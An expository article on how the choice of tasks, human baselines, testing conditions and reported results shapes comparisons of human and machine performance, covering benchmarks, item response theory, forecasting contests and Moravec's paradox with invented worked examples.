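# Selection effects in comparisons of human and machine performance

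## What is a selection effect in a comparison of people and machines?

Researchers compare human and machine performance by scoring people and a machine on the same tasks. Claims that artificial intelligence has reached or passed "human level" often rest on such comparisons. The tasks are not a random sample of everything people do, because someone chooses them, along with the people who take the test and the results to publish. A selection effect is a pattern in the recorded cases that arises from how those cases came to be recorded rather than from the full set of cases. For example, a hospital doctor who sees only patients ill enough to come in will overestimate how dangerous a disease is, because people with mild cases stay at home.

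One such choice can change whether a model outperforms people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 960 pairs of an image and a question from ten existing tests to people and to 20 vision-language models, which are AI systems that process pictures together with text. Each question had two possible answers. Of the several viewing conditions for people, one showed them the image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, and they answered 66.9% correctly. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. The models and questions were the same in both comparisons, so whether seven of the models did better than people depends on how long the people could look and when they read the question.

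### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), add that a community of researchers has to adopt the set as its shared framework for comparing methods. A benchmark is therefore selected twice, first by the people who assemble the tasks and then by the researchers who adopt them. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks, on which a score of 50% means only that the system solved half of them. If the designers chose tasks of about the same difficulty, a small gain in ability near that difficulty changes the score a lot, while a large gain elsewhere may barely change it.

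The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people, used as the reference for machines on the same tasks. Benchmark makers often don't say who the people were, or give no human score at all. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of picture questions. They found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to makers who state human performance and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert.

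The human range on a task is the span from beginner to best human performance. For chess, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts it at roughly 800 to 2800 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. A baseline is a single point in that span. Because people differ so much, the result of a comparison depends on which people set the baseline. A chess program rated 1500 is above a baseline of beginners and far below a baseline of grandmasters.

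The overlap region is the set of tasks at which both people and current machines sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is outside it because a working computer always succeeds. The region shifts as machines improve, so a task can enter it one year and leave it a few years later.

A crossing point is the date or difficulty at which the measured machine score first equals or exceeds the human baseline. A benchmark can have more than one crossing point. ForecastBench scores the probabilities that people and AI systems assign to future events, and its human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched the superforecasters in May 2026 on questions that a program generates from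 statistical series such as economic data. On questions from prediction platforms, which more often call for judgement about one-off events, no AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast until July. A benchmark with a different mix of these questions could well have had a different overall crossing date.

Parity means equal ability over a stated set of tasks. Equal scores on one benchmark are evidence of parity, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the benchmark's tasks relate to the stated set. The institute claims parity only "on ForecastBench" and describes its results as more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

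### Floor and ceiling effects

Two scores can also agree because the tasks are too easy or too hard to reveal a difference between the person and the machine. In an invented example, a person and a machine each attempt three sets of ten problems. Both score 10 on easy sums and 0 on problems far beyond either of them. On crossword clues, the person scores 8 and the machine 5. Only the crossword scores give information about which of them is better at the problems set. The machine may be a million times faster at the sums, but it cannot score more than 10, and one of the two may have come close on all ten hard problems without earning a mark. This loss of information is called a floor effect when nearly every attempt fails and a ceiling effect when nearly every attempt succeeds.

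*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the ceiling with a forecaster who has shown no skill by always being right about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. For the floor, AI Impacts cites one sitting of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The zeros do not mean that those entrants were equally good at mathematics.

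In a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score expected from guessing. Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options, between two and five per question, on 192 of their items, which lowered the guessing rate from 50% to about 25%. Dual encoders, which are models that process the picture and the question separately, then fell to chance. When several models are at chance, their scores on those items no longer show which is more capable.

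### The general form

Let A be the machine's score on a task and H the human baseline on the same task. For some target set of tasks, say all the work that an accounting firm does in a year, the quantity of interest is the share of tasks on which the machine does at least as well as people. Write it P(A ≥ H). (Some critics doubt that a sensible target set exists for ability in general, which is a separate dispute.) What a reader of the published record can see is a different quantity: P(A ≥ H | recorded), the same share among only those tasks for which somebody made the comparison and published it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

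P(A ≥ H | recorded) = P(A ≥ H) × P(recorded | A ≥ H) / P(recorded)

The recorded share equals the true share when comparisons are equally likely to enter the record for tasks where the machine does at least as well as people and for tasks where people do better. The recorded share is too high when comparisons from the first group are more likely to enter, and too low when they are less likely to.

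Suppose a machine does at least as well as people on 800 of 1,000 tasks. Researchers find most of those 800 uninteresting and record comparisons for only 5% of them, which makes 40. They record 20% of the 200 tasks on which people do better, which also makes 40. A reader who sees this even split would conclude that the machine and people are about equal, although the machine does at least as well on 80% of the tasks. Now suppose the machine does at least as well on only 200 tasks, and researchers record 20% of those and 5% of the other 800. The record again contains 40 of each. A reader who sees only the record therefore cannot tell whether the machine is far ahead or far behind.

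Recording only a few comparisons does not by itself distort the result. If the researchers in the first case had recorded 5% of the tasks on both sides, the recorded share would have stayed at 80%. A larger record does not help if the same habits produce it, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong share.

The sign "≥" counts ties in the machine's favour. Tasks on which everyone fails and tasks on which everyone succeeds both count as cases where the machine does at least as well. A target set full of impossible or trivial tasks would therefore give a high P(A ≥ H) that has little to do with ability, so the number of ties should be stated next to the share.

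### Three filters

Selection enters a comparison through the choice of tasks, the choice of people and their working conditions, and the choice of results to report. The choices of tasks and results determine what "recorded" means in the formula. The choice of people changes H, and so moves a task from one side of the comparison to the other without removing it from the record.

Raji and colleagues looked at how tasks get into benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities such as "language understanding". They would expect benchmark makers to choose tasks systematically, or from a theory of the ability, but the tasks looked to them more like "samples of convenience", built from whatever the team had to hand. Comparisons also leave out whole classes of task. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that programmers automate thousands of easy jobs that nobody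 thinks worth comparing with human work. *BetterBench* treats the human score as "not applicable" for tasks that no person can do. That is reasonable in a grading scheme, but it means that a machine's successes on such tasks have no human score to exceed.

The idea that the choice of domain determines whether people or machines look able goes back to the best-known proposal for comparing them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He raised the objection that the game favours the person, since a man who tried to pass for a machine would be "given away at once by slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic." In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer comes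 after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. He also noted that a machine built for the game would have to make deliberate mistakes, because accurate arithmetic would give it away.

The underlying objection is that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, and set it aside only because it would not matter if a machine could play the game well. He was also open about having chosen the domain. He did not want to penalize the machine for losing beauty competitions or the man for losing a race against an aeroplane, and the typed format excludes both. In the same paper, he described a sampling problem. People who have seen many machines, all of them ugly and good for one narrow purpose, conclude that machines must be like that. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody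 speaks English.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) observe that AI researchers tend to draw their human baselines from people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. Other baselines come from specialists. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70%, but that average doesn't measure how other people would do. Romero and colleagues propose replacing the single average with a scale tied to the whole world's population. With base 10, one person in ten would succeed at a task of level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. This makes "human level" more exact, but nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so the scale relies partly on a language model's extrapolation from the groups that did take the tests.

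Conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. For V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% on a sample of its items under the most favourable of the four conditions. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the answer formats differed and a fixed-size display may have made some details impossible to see. The example still illustrates the problem, because most benchmark papers do not report such conditions. Comparisons are also harder when people and models are tested at different times. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and warns that its statistical extrapolation from them is becoming less reliable. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reports that the first superforecasters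 and the newest models at the time had answered none of the same questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for question difficulty.

The choice of results includes reporting bias, the tendency to publish successes and not failures. It also includes a milder effect, where people repeat some true results and not others. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots on the prediction site Metaculus. The professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, and led a team of all 274 bots by 12.08. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Wilson published all three results, but a reader who sees only one could conclude that machines have caught up, that they are far behind, or that the best people still beat the best machines.

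Defenders of human ability also select their examples. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the ForecastBench results in *Not So Fast*. *Not So Fast* recounts how the company's forecasters stayed calm about American interest rates after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, when the futures markets swung the wrong way. The company has an interest in the comparison, and it chose this episode after the outcome was known. The episode may well be typical of its forecasters, but a few episodes chosen this way cannot establish how often superforecasters do better.

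### Two claims to test

The first claim is that people mostly test machines against humans on tasks in the overlap region, where the result is in some doubt. If that is right, the record will contain many close contests even when one side would win easily on most tasks in the target set.

The second claim is that many crossing points occur because comparisons gather in the overlap region, not because machines have reached parity with people. On tasks chosen because the two sides are close, a modest improvement is enough to move the machine from just below the baseline to just above it, and this may happen on several benchmarks within a short time. *Nature* once ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks" over a report that AI systems nearly matched or exceeded people in reading comprehension, image classification and competition mathematics. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic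 tasks*, which repeats the headline and adds "Really?", objects that the statement rests on particular benchmarks. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the headline is false. Comparisons could gather in the overlap region even if machines were equal to people, or well ahead of them, over the whole target set. The second claim therefore needs evidence beyond the first, above all from tasks chosen without regard to how close the contest would be.

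## Why do comparisons gather where both people and machines can perform?

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the advancing performance of computers to water slowly rising over a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In his account, the water began to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by the late 1990s. People compare themselves with machines at the shoreline. Nobody times a clerk against a computer at addition any more, and entering a robot in a contest of social skill would have had little point in 1998.

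The tasks on which people and machines seem comparable also change over time. Chess players reported signs of mind in their machine opponents, and Moravec argued that people had once reacted the same way to machine arithmetic. They hailed the early calculating machines as "giant brains", though he thought that feeling was hard to recapture now.

In his blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander wondered why searching millions of moves and having good intuitions so often work about equally well. A reader called alexsloat gave one of the plainest statements of the selection hypothesis in the comments, replying that people hold contests only where both sides have a plausible chance, and that nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets or in political gladhanding. The comment doesn't count cases, but test makers work under several pressures that would produce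 the same pattern even if none of them cared about a close contest.

### Questions that tell test-takers apart

Test makers tend to drop items (single questions or tasks) that almost everyone fails or almost everyone passes, since the results vary so little. If a test-taker passes an item with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

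Item response theory, a branch of statistics that developed around human testing, quantifies this. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. The chance of passing is P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the information an item provides about the test-taker's ability as a²P(1 − P). When a = 1, an item whose difficulty equals the test-taker's ability provides 0.25 units of information, about as much as 25 items that the test-taker has a 1% chance of passing.

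Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected the answers of 192 language models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, and discarded every item on which all the models got the same result. Keeping such items can waste money and harm the analysis, because the estimated difficulty of an item that is far too hard or too easy tends towards infinity. A program then chose items for each model one at a time, always taking the most informative item at the current estimate of the model's ability. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items were enough to recover the full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise reports that items close to the model's ability are the most informative on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. A tester on a budget therefore has a strong reason to ask questions that the model passes about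 half the time.

That explains why items gather near the ability of machines, but such items could still be trivial for people. For items to gather where both can perform, they must also be selected by how people do on them. Exams provide this selection, because examiners choose questions that separate students. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo recounts how AI researchers took up American school science exams. At first no system came close to passing the fourth-grade exam, for pupils aged about nine or ten. Three years later, researchers were reporting good results on school science questions. If AI researchers borrow an exam and keep the items on which models differ, each remaining item distinguishes among both people and machines.

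Benchmark makers follow this logic only partly. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and compares each set with an even spread over its own range. In ten benchmarks, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the range to be evenly spread. The other 15 were closer to even, so most of these benchmarks are not tightly bunched at one level of difficulty. The estimates are based only on models' answers, so they don't show where each range lies relative to human ability.

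### Tasks that machines fail now and may pass soon

Developers usually build a benchmark to guide or measure progress, and a test that current systems already pass can't do either. The programmer ezyang (2025), who keeps a personal benchmark, adds a task only if a leading model has failed it and success still looks within reach. *AutoBencher* (2024) describes a program that searches for good test sets, and one of its criteria is difficulty for existing models, to leave "headroom for future improvement". In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 reports that benchmark makers are often advised to keep scores at launch as low as possible, and argues against this advice.

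That advice alone would lead to impossible tasks, but developers also need some systems to succeed. According to Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a competition works when the best entrants can at least partly succeed. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, was first too hard for systems and then too easy. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to work out who "they" are. No system did well enough in the first round of a 2016 contest to reach the planned second round. Within a few years language models reached about 90% on a standard set of these questions and reviewers were asking for a harder test, so the challenge could rank systems only during the years in between.

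Developers usually want people to pass as well. The rules for Terminal Bench, a set of computer tasks for AI agents, require that someone who knows exactly what to do could finish within the time allowed (Bercovich 2026, *Good Benchmarks*). Hernández-Orallo describes a family of newer tests that their makers intend to be easy for people and hard for the best AI. This preference favors tasks on which people outperform machines, so a survey of newly launched benchmarks would make machines look weaker than they are over the full set of tasks.

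### Answers that are cheap to check

Most benchmarks need a way to mark thousands of attempts without debating each one. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists four properties that make this possible: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the answer. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have had these properties, and that benchmarks without them struggle to catch on. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because it sets no objectively checkable target. It favors tasks such as rebuilding a particular existing game, where a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's.

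Tests are usually limited to problems people can solve, because somebody has to know the answer to write the key. Bercovich asks every task author for a worked solution or a convincing argument that one exists. But a computer can check a proof that no person has found, and Cohn mentions a library of problems for theorem-proving programs that includes unsolved ones.

The same requirement tends to bring in tasks that machines are good at. If a program can score an attempt in seconds, developers can also use it in training, having a system make many attempts and adjusting it based on the scores. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei calls this a law, but nobody has measured the proportionality. If it is roughly right, testers and trainers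 are drawn to the same tasks, and comparisons are more likely to exist for tasks on which machines have been trained the most. The record would then make machines look better than they are, whereas launching tests that machines fail has the opposite effect. Which effect is larger probably depends on how long after a test's launch someone reads the scores.

### Work and games that people already care about

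Public interest can attract the funding that machines need to perform a task people already can. A chart in Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) shows that the computers AI researchers used barely grew in power between 1960 and 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as computing became cheaper. Chess was the major visible exception. Its prestige attracted the resources of large computer companies, and chess programs rose from beginner to world-champion strength.

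A commenter on Alexander's post, D.O., adds that chess may have kept its audience because computers stayed within the human range for so long. Few people would watch robots play football against humans, or watch anyone race a computer at square roots. Tasks on which machines cross the human range slowly are also more likely to be within that range at any given time. If machines took one year to cross it on half of all tasks and 20 years on the other half, with crossings starting at random dates, about 20 of every 21 tasks within the range on any given day would be slow ones. Most contests in a survey taken that day would therefore be long, close struggles, even though machines cross the range quickly on half of all tasks.

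Employers have a more practical interest in tasks that both people and machines can do. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson writes in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that once a machine can replicate what people do in a task, managers can replace the people and often will. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's edition of the essay (2022) quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who thought real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Test makers have taken up the idea of measuring machines against paid work. Terminal Bench accepts a task only if somebody is paid to do it. *JobBench* (2026) selects the workflows that experts most want to hand over, and criticizes other workplace benchmarks for "telling a replacement story". Both start from existing jobs, so they leave out tasks that no person can do.

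Commercial interest only partly explains which jobs appear. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto all 1,016 occupations in the American labour market. The benchmarks focused heavily on programming, while employment and economic value were concentrated elsewhere. One likely reason is that a tester can check a program by running it.

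### A worked example

A hypothetical model shows how much of the closeness a filter alone could produce. It measures difficulty in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of success, +3 means about 95%, −3 means about 5%, and −10 means roughly one in 22,000.

Suppose each task has one value for how well people do and another for how well machines do. Both values are spread evenly between −10 and +10, and they are independent. If we keep only the tasks with both values between −3 and +3, that interval covers 6 of the 20 units, so 30% of tasks qualify for people, 30% for machines, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% for both. Two values drawn at random from an interval of length L are L/3 apart on average, so the average gap between people and machines falls from 20/3, or about 6.7, to 6/3, or 2.

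| Tasks kept (invented model) | Share of all tasks | Average gap | Tasks with a gap above 6 | Tasks on which the machine leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 6.7 | 49% | 50% |
| Machines between −3 and +3 | 30% | 5.2 | 40% | 50% |
| Machines and people both between −3 and +3 | 9% | 2.0 | 0% | 50% |

A gap of 6.7 means that one side's odds of success are about 800 times the other's, and a gap of 2 means about seven times. A reader who sees only the remaining tasks would think people and machines are fairly well matched, although the two abilities are unrelated. Most of the drop occurs only when both conditions apply. Choosing tasks only because they separate machines from one another, as in the second row, still leaves wide gaps.

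The last column does not change because the filter treats people and machines alike. By symmetry, the machine leads on half the tasks before and after filtering, though the gaps shrink. Only a filter that treats people and machines differently can raise one side's share of wins. Suppose developers keep only tasks that people pass more than half the time and machines pass less than half the time. People then lead on every task in the test, although they lead on only half of all tasks.

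The assumption of independence matters because, if tasks that are hard for people also tend to be hard for machines, gaps would be smaller to begin with and the filter would remove less.

### What falls outside

Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Alexander's post, points out that "computer" was once a job title. Electronic machines overtook the people who held that job so quickly that nobody graphed the machines' progress toward human performance. Sotala gives searching through large sets of documents as another example, and says that attention always shifts to what machines still cannot do. Such cases rarely appear in a list of comparisons.

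Some tasks have no human score. Hernández-Orallo notes that AI creates new tasks that only machines do. *The Turing Trap* suggests that there may be many tasks without human scores, since it is often easier for a machine to reach superhuman performance in a new domain than to match ordinary people at what they do regularly. If so, comparisons that leave these tasks out make machines look less capable than they are.

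Physical and social tasks are missing for a different reason. Cohn cites the games researcher Julian Togelius, who calls robots perhaps the most obvious test bed for AI but recommends video games instead, because robots are expensive and physically complex, and experiments with them are slow. Comforting a baby or winning over a room of voters would be even harder to score. People have probably held large leads over machines on many such tasks, and those leads are missing from the record too. Some may since have shrunk without anyone measuring the change.

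It would help to know which kind of omission is larger. But as Sotala says, nobody has a good theory of what counts as one task, so nobody knows what a representative sample of all tasks would look like. The answer depends heavily on whether "arithmetic" counts as one task or as a million different sums.

### Explanations other than selection

Machines could also score close to people on tasks that nobody chose for closeness, possibly because people taught them. The commenter tjohnson314 notes that grandmasters tuned the parameters of chess engines by hand, and that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing. A system that imitates people should make many of the same moves and mistakes, and do best where people have written most. This closeness would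 be a real similarity in ability.

Two tests would help to separate this explanation from selection. In the first, a researcher would draw tasks at random from a list made for another purpose, such as a log of everything an office did in a month. Wide gaps between human and machine performance should appear if selection produces the closeness, but the gaps should stay narrow if imitation does. In the second, developers would train a system without human examples and test it on the same tasks. If imitation produces the closeness, the gaps should change. Go offers a partial version of the second test. Cohn writes that AlphaGo relied on a lot of human-coded knowledge, while its successor AlphaZero learned from the rules alone by playing itself. But AlphaGo had already beaten a champion, so learning from experts did not confine it to their level once it also practised against itself. Imitation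 may therefore hold machines near human level only where they have no other source of feedback.

Errors in an answer key can make scores closer than the abilities being tested. Reiter (2025), in *we need better llm benchmarks*, suggests that about 90% may be the highest possible score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, because the key marks some correct answers wrong. Jason Wei writes in *Successful language model evals* that he stopped using Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, when an apparent error by GPT-4 had become more likely to be an error in the key. Keys are usually more accurate than these. A survey of ten datasets, cited by Cohn, found an average error rate of 3.4%.

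Errors in the answer key can even reverse the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. A machine that answers all 100 correctly scores 90. A person who gets 88 of the 90 sound questions right and gives the key's wrong answer on six of the others scores 94. Such shared mistakes are quite possible if the person and the key's author learned from the same textbook. Correcting the key without changing the questions would help show whether key errors or selection explains the close scores. The machine should pull ahead if key errors kept the scores close, but the scores should change little if the questions were chosen because people and machines scored similarly on them.

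Human judges can impose a similar limit. Cohn describes a contest for programs that design video-game levels, in which judges rate how fun and creative each level is. A judge who cannot tell excellent work from good work will give both the same mark. A contest to seem human, such as the Loebner Prize for chatbots, has a limit by definition, because the best possible result is to be mistaken for a person. A researcher could test whether judges impose a limit by having them rate work that also has a measurable outcome, such as a business plan that somebody then carries out, and checking whether the outcomes differ more than the ratings do.

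### Where decisions about work arise

Focusing comparisons on tasks that both people and machines can do to some extent is useful in practice, despite the complaint that this focus is biased, because these are the tasks for which employers must choose between replacing people, assisting them and leaving the work alone. An employer does not need a benchmark to decide whether a person or a computer should add up the accounts, and has no decision to make about a task that no machine can attempt. A random sample of all conceivable tasks would therefore be mostly useless to someone making that choice. Brynjolfsson argues that managers will often use machines that replicate human abilities to replace people, so these tasks also matter for wages and bargaining power. *JobBench* collects the same kind of tasks with the aim of helping workers, by finding out which work AI could relieve them of.

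The reply justifies many of the choices test makers have made, but not all of them. If they had chosen tasks for their usefulness in decisions, benchmarks should follow employment and economic value, but the mapping onto American occupations showed that they are skewed towards programming. Tasks chosen to inform decisions are also a poor basis for claims about ability in general. A firm can learn from close contests which of its tasks to hand over to machines this year without learning how far machines are ahead or behind on the tasks that nobody thought worth testing.

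## Are tasks that are hard for people easy for machines?

Many AI researchers hold that tasks which are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. They call this Moravec's paradox, after a passage in Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. If it is true, a forecaster could rank jobs by how much people struggle with them and expect machines to take over the hardest ones first. The way tasks are selected for comparison could also produce this pattern, but only if it favoured tasks with a wide gap between human and machine performance. Contests and benchmarks tend to favour tasks with a narrow gap.

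### What Moravec claimed

Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to match a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the experience behind this remark. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

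Some researchers suspected a selection effect. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes a passage of the book in which Moravec recalls that creators of reasoning programs seemed to blame the poor results in robotics on the intellect of the people the field attracted. He thought this was snobbery, and that further demonstrations had made it clear that the tasks themselves differed in difficulty.

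In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. For arithmetic, he cited a computer that had calculated π to more than a billion decimal places in 1989. The longest calculation by hand, which William Shanks finished in 1873 after several years, ran to 707 digits, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. For vision, Moravec compared the retina's nerve circuits with programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match one retina.

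Moravec's claim is about a few broad groups of skills, and it doesn't imply that every task that is hard for people is easy for machines, or the reverse. He also expected the deficit to shrink, with hardware matching even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. The popular version is broader. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that it is "often easier" to get machines to do things that are very hard for people, such as solving complex mathematical problems, playing Go or translating between hundreds of languages. Without "often", this would be a rule for predicting machine difficulty from human difficulty.

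### Four combinations of easy and hard

In a January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that nobody had tested this rule. A test would measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, and plot the results. Some tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Narayanan argues that the sample is skewed because AI researchers mostly ignore such tasks, finding the easy ones dull and the hard ones unlikely to yield progress they can report.

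Researchers care about the tasks on which people and machines differ. Football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, is a good test of progress because people have proved that it can be done. Companies invest heavily in web search, a task that is hard for people and easy for machines, because it makes workers more productive. If researchers discard the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, they will find a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines among the rest.

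An earlier forum post had attributed the belief to memory instead of research interests. People remember the cases that surprise them, and nobody is surprised that single-digit sums are easy for both people and computers. The post concluded that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide, in either direction, to how hard it is for machines, which is a weaker claim than the popular paradox.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 tasks are spread evenly over the four combinations, and people hear about every task on which humans and machines differ but only one in ten of the others.

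| Kind of task (invented numbers) | All tasks | Share that people hear about | Tasks that people hear about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Hard for both | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 250 | 100% | 250 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 250 | 100% | 250 |

When half the tasks are easy for people and half are easy for machines, the correlation is the number of tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, minus the number that are easy for only one, divided by the total. For all 1,000 tasks this gives (500 − 500)/1,000 = 0. For the 550 tasks that people hear about, it gives (50 − 500)/550, or about −0.82. A guess that a task is easy for machines exactly when it is hard for people is right for ten in every eleven of those 550 tasks, but for only half of the full set.

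The filter could even make a positive correlation look negative. If people and machines agreed on 700 of the 1,000 tasks, the true correlation would be +0.4, but the filter would leave 70 tasks on which they agree and 300 on which they differ, giving a correlation of about −0.62. The true correlation would have to be about +0.82 for the remaining tasks to show no correlation.

The result depends on the one-in-ten figure, and nobody has measured how much less attention these tasks get. If people heard of half of them instead of one in ten, a true correlation of zero would appear as −0.33. The arithmetic therefore shows only that neglect could have created the paradox.

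Narayanan has some evidence that people change their examples to fit the paradox. They used to cite computer vision as a skill that is easy for humans but hard for machines. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) sharply improved machines' ability to recognize objects, and people stopped citing vision. If people replace each example once machines master it, the paradox will seem true however much machines improve.

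### A separate scale for each kind of task

A commenter on the forum post doubted that one scale of difficulty could cover all tasks. The commenter pictured a separate scale from 0 to 10 for each kind of task, with each step up meaning a tenfold increase in difficulty. For handling symbols, people might find 3 items easy and 30 very difficult, a range of about 0.5 to 1.5. For recognizing objects, the human range might be 8 to 9. The figures are only illustrations, but in both cases the human range covers only about one of the ten steps.

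Suppose machines can currently manage anything up to 5 on both scales. Every symbol task that people can do is then trivial for machines, while even the object recognition that people find easy is far beyond what machines can do. If better algorithms raise the machine limit for object recognition, it will eventually pass through the short stretch between 8 and 9, and object recognition will enter the overlap region only at that point. This would explain how the record can contain both close contests and the wide gaps of Moravec's paradox. The close contests come from the few scales on which the machine limit currently lies within the human range, and the wide gaps from all the others.

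The picture is also consistent with the same tasks of one kind being harder for both people and machines. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) found this in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families: making 24 out of four numbers, finding the shortest path through a maze, placing rooks so that none attacks another, Minesweeper and Sudoku. They estimated difficulty for people by the median time taken to reach a correct answer, and for each model by the median number of reasoning tokens (small units of text) it generated to reach one.

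Within a family of puzzles, those that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens. The average correlations between people and each model were between 0.59 and 0.72, about as high as those between models. When Wang and colleagues pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models but easier than average for people.

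An invented example shows how the sign of the correlation can flip. Three mazes take people 2, 3 and 4 minutes and take a model 8, 9 and 10 units of effort, while three sums take people 8, 9 and 10 minutes and the model 2, 3 and 4 units. The correlation is a perfect +1 within each family but −0.86 over all six puzzles. Adding three puzzles that are easy for both (2, 3 and 4 on each measure) and three that are hard for both (8, 9 and 10) changes the overall correlation to +0.07. The sign of the overall correlation therefore depends on which families are included, even if the puzzles within each family are picked fairly.

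The results of Wang and colleagues support both sides to some extent. They chose puzzles that people and models could all solve reliably, so their negative correlation appeared entirely among tasks that Narayanan would count as easy for both, and his filter cannot have caused it. But the correlation depends on only five puzzle families, and mainly on two of them, which is too few to say anything about tasks in general. Time and tokens also measure effort, and people and models do not necessarily make more mistakes on puzzles that take longer. The agreement within families is better supported, because it appears for all three models and does not depend on how the families compare with one another.

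### Evolution as an explanation

Moravec had a reason to expect the pattern even in a fair sample of tasks. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it, but this was not obvious until recently because there were no machines to compare them with.

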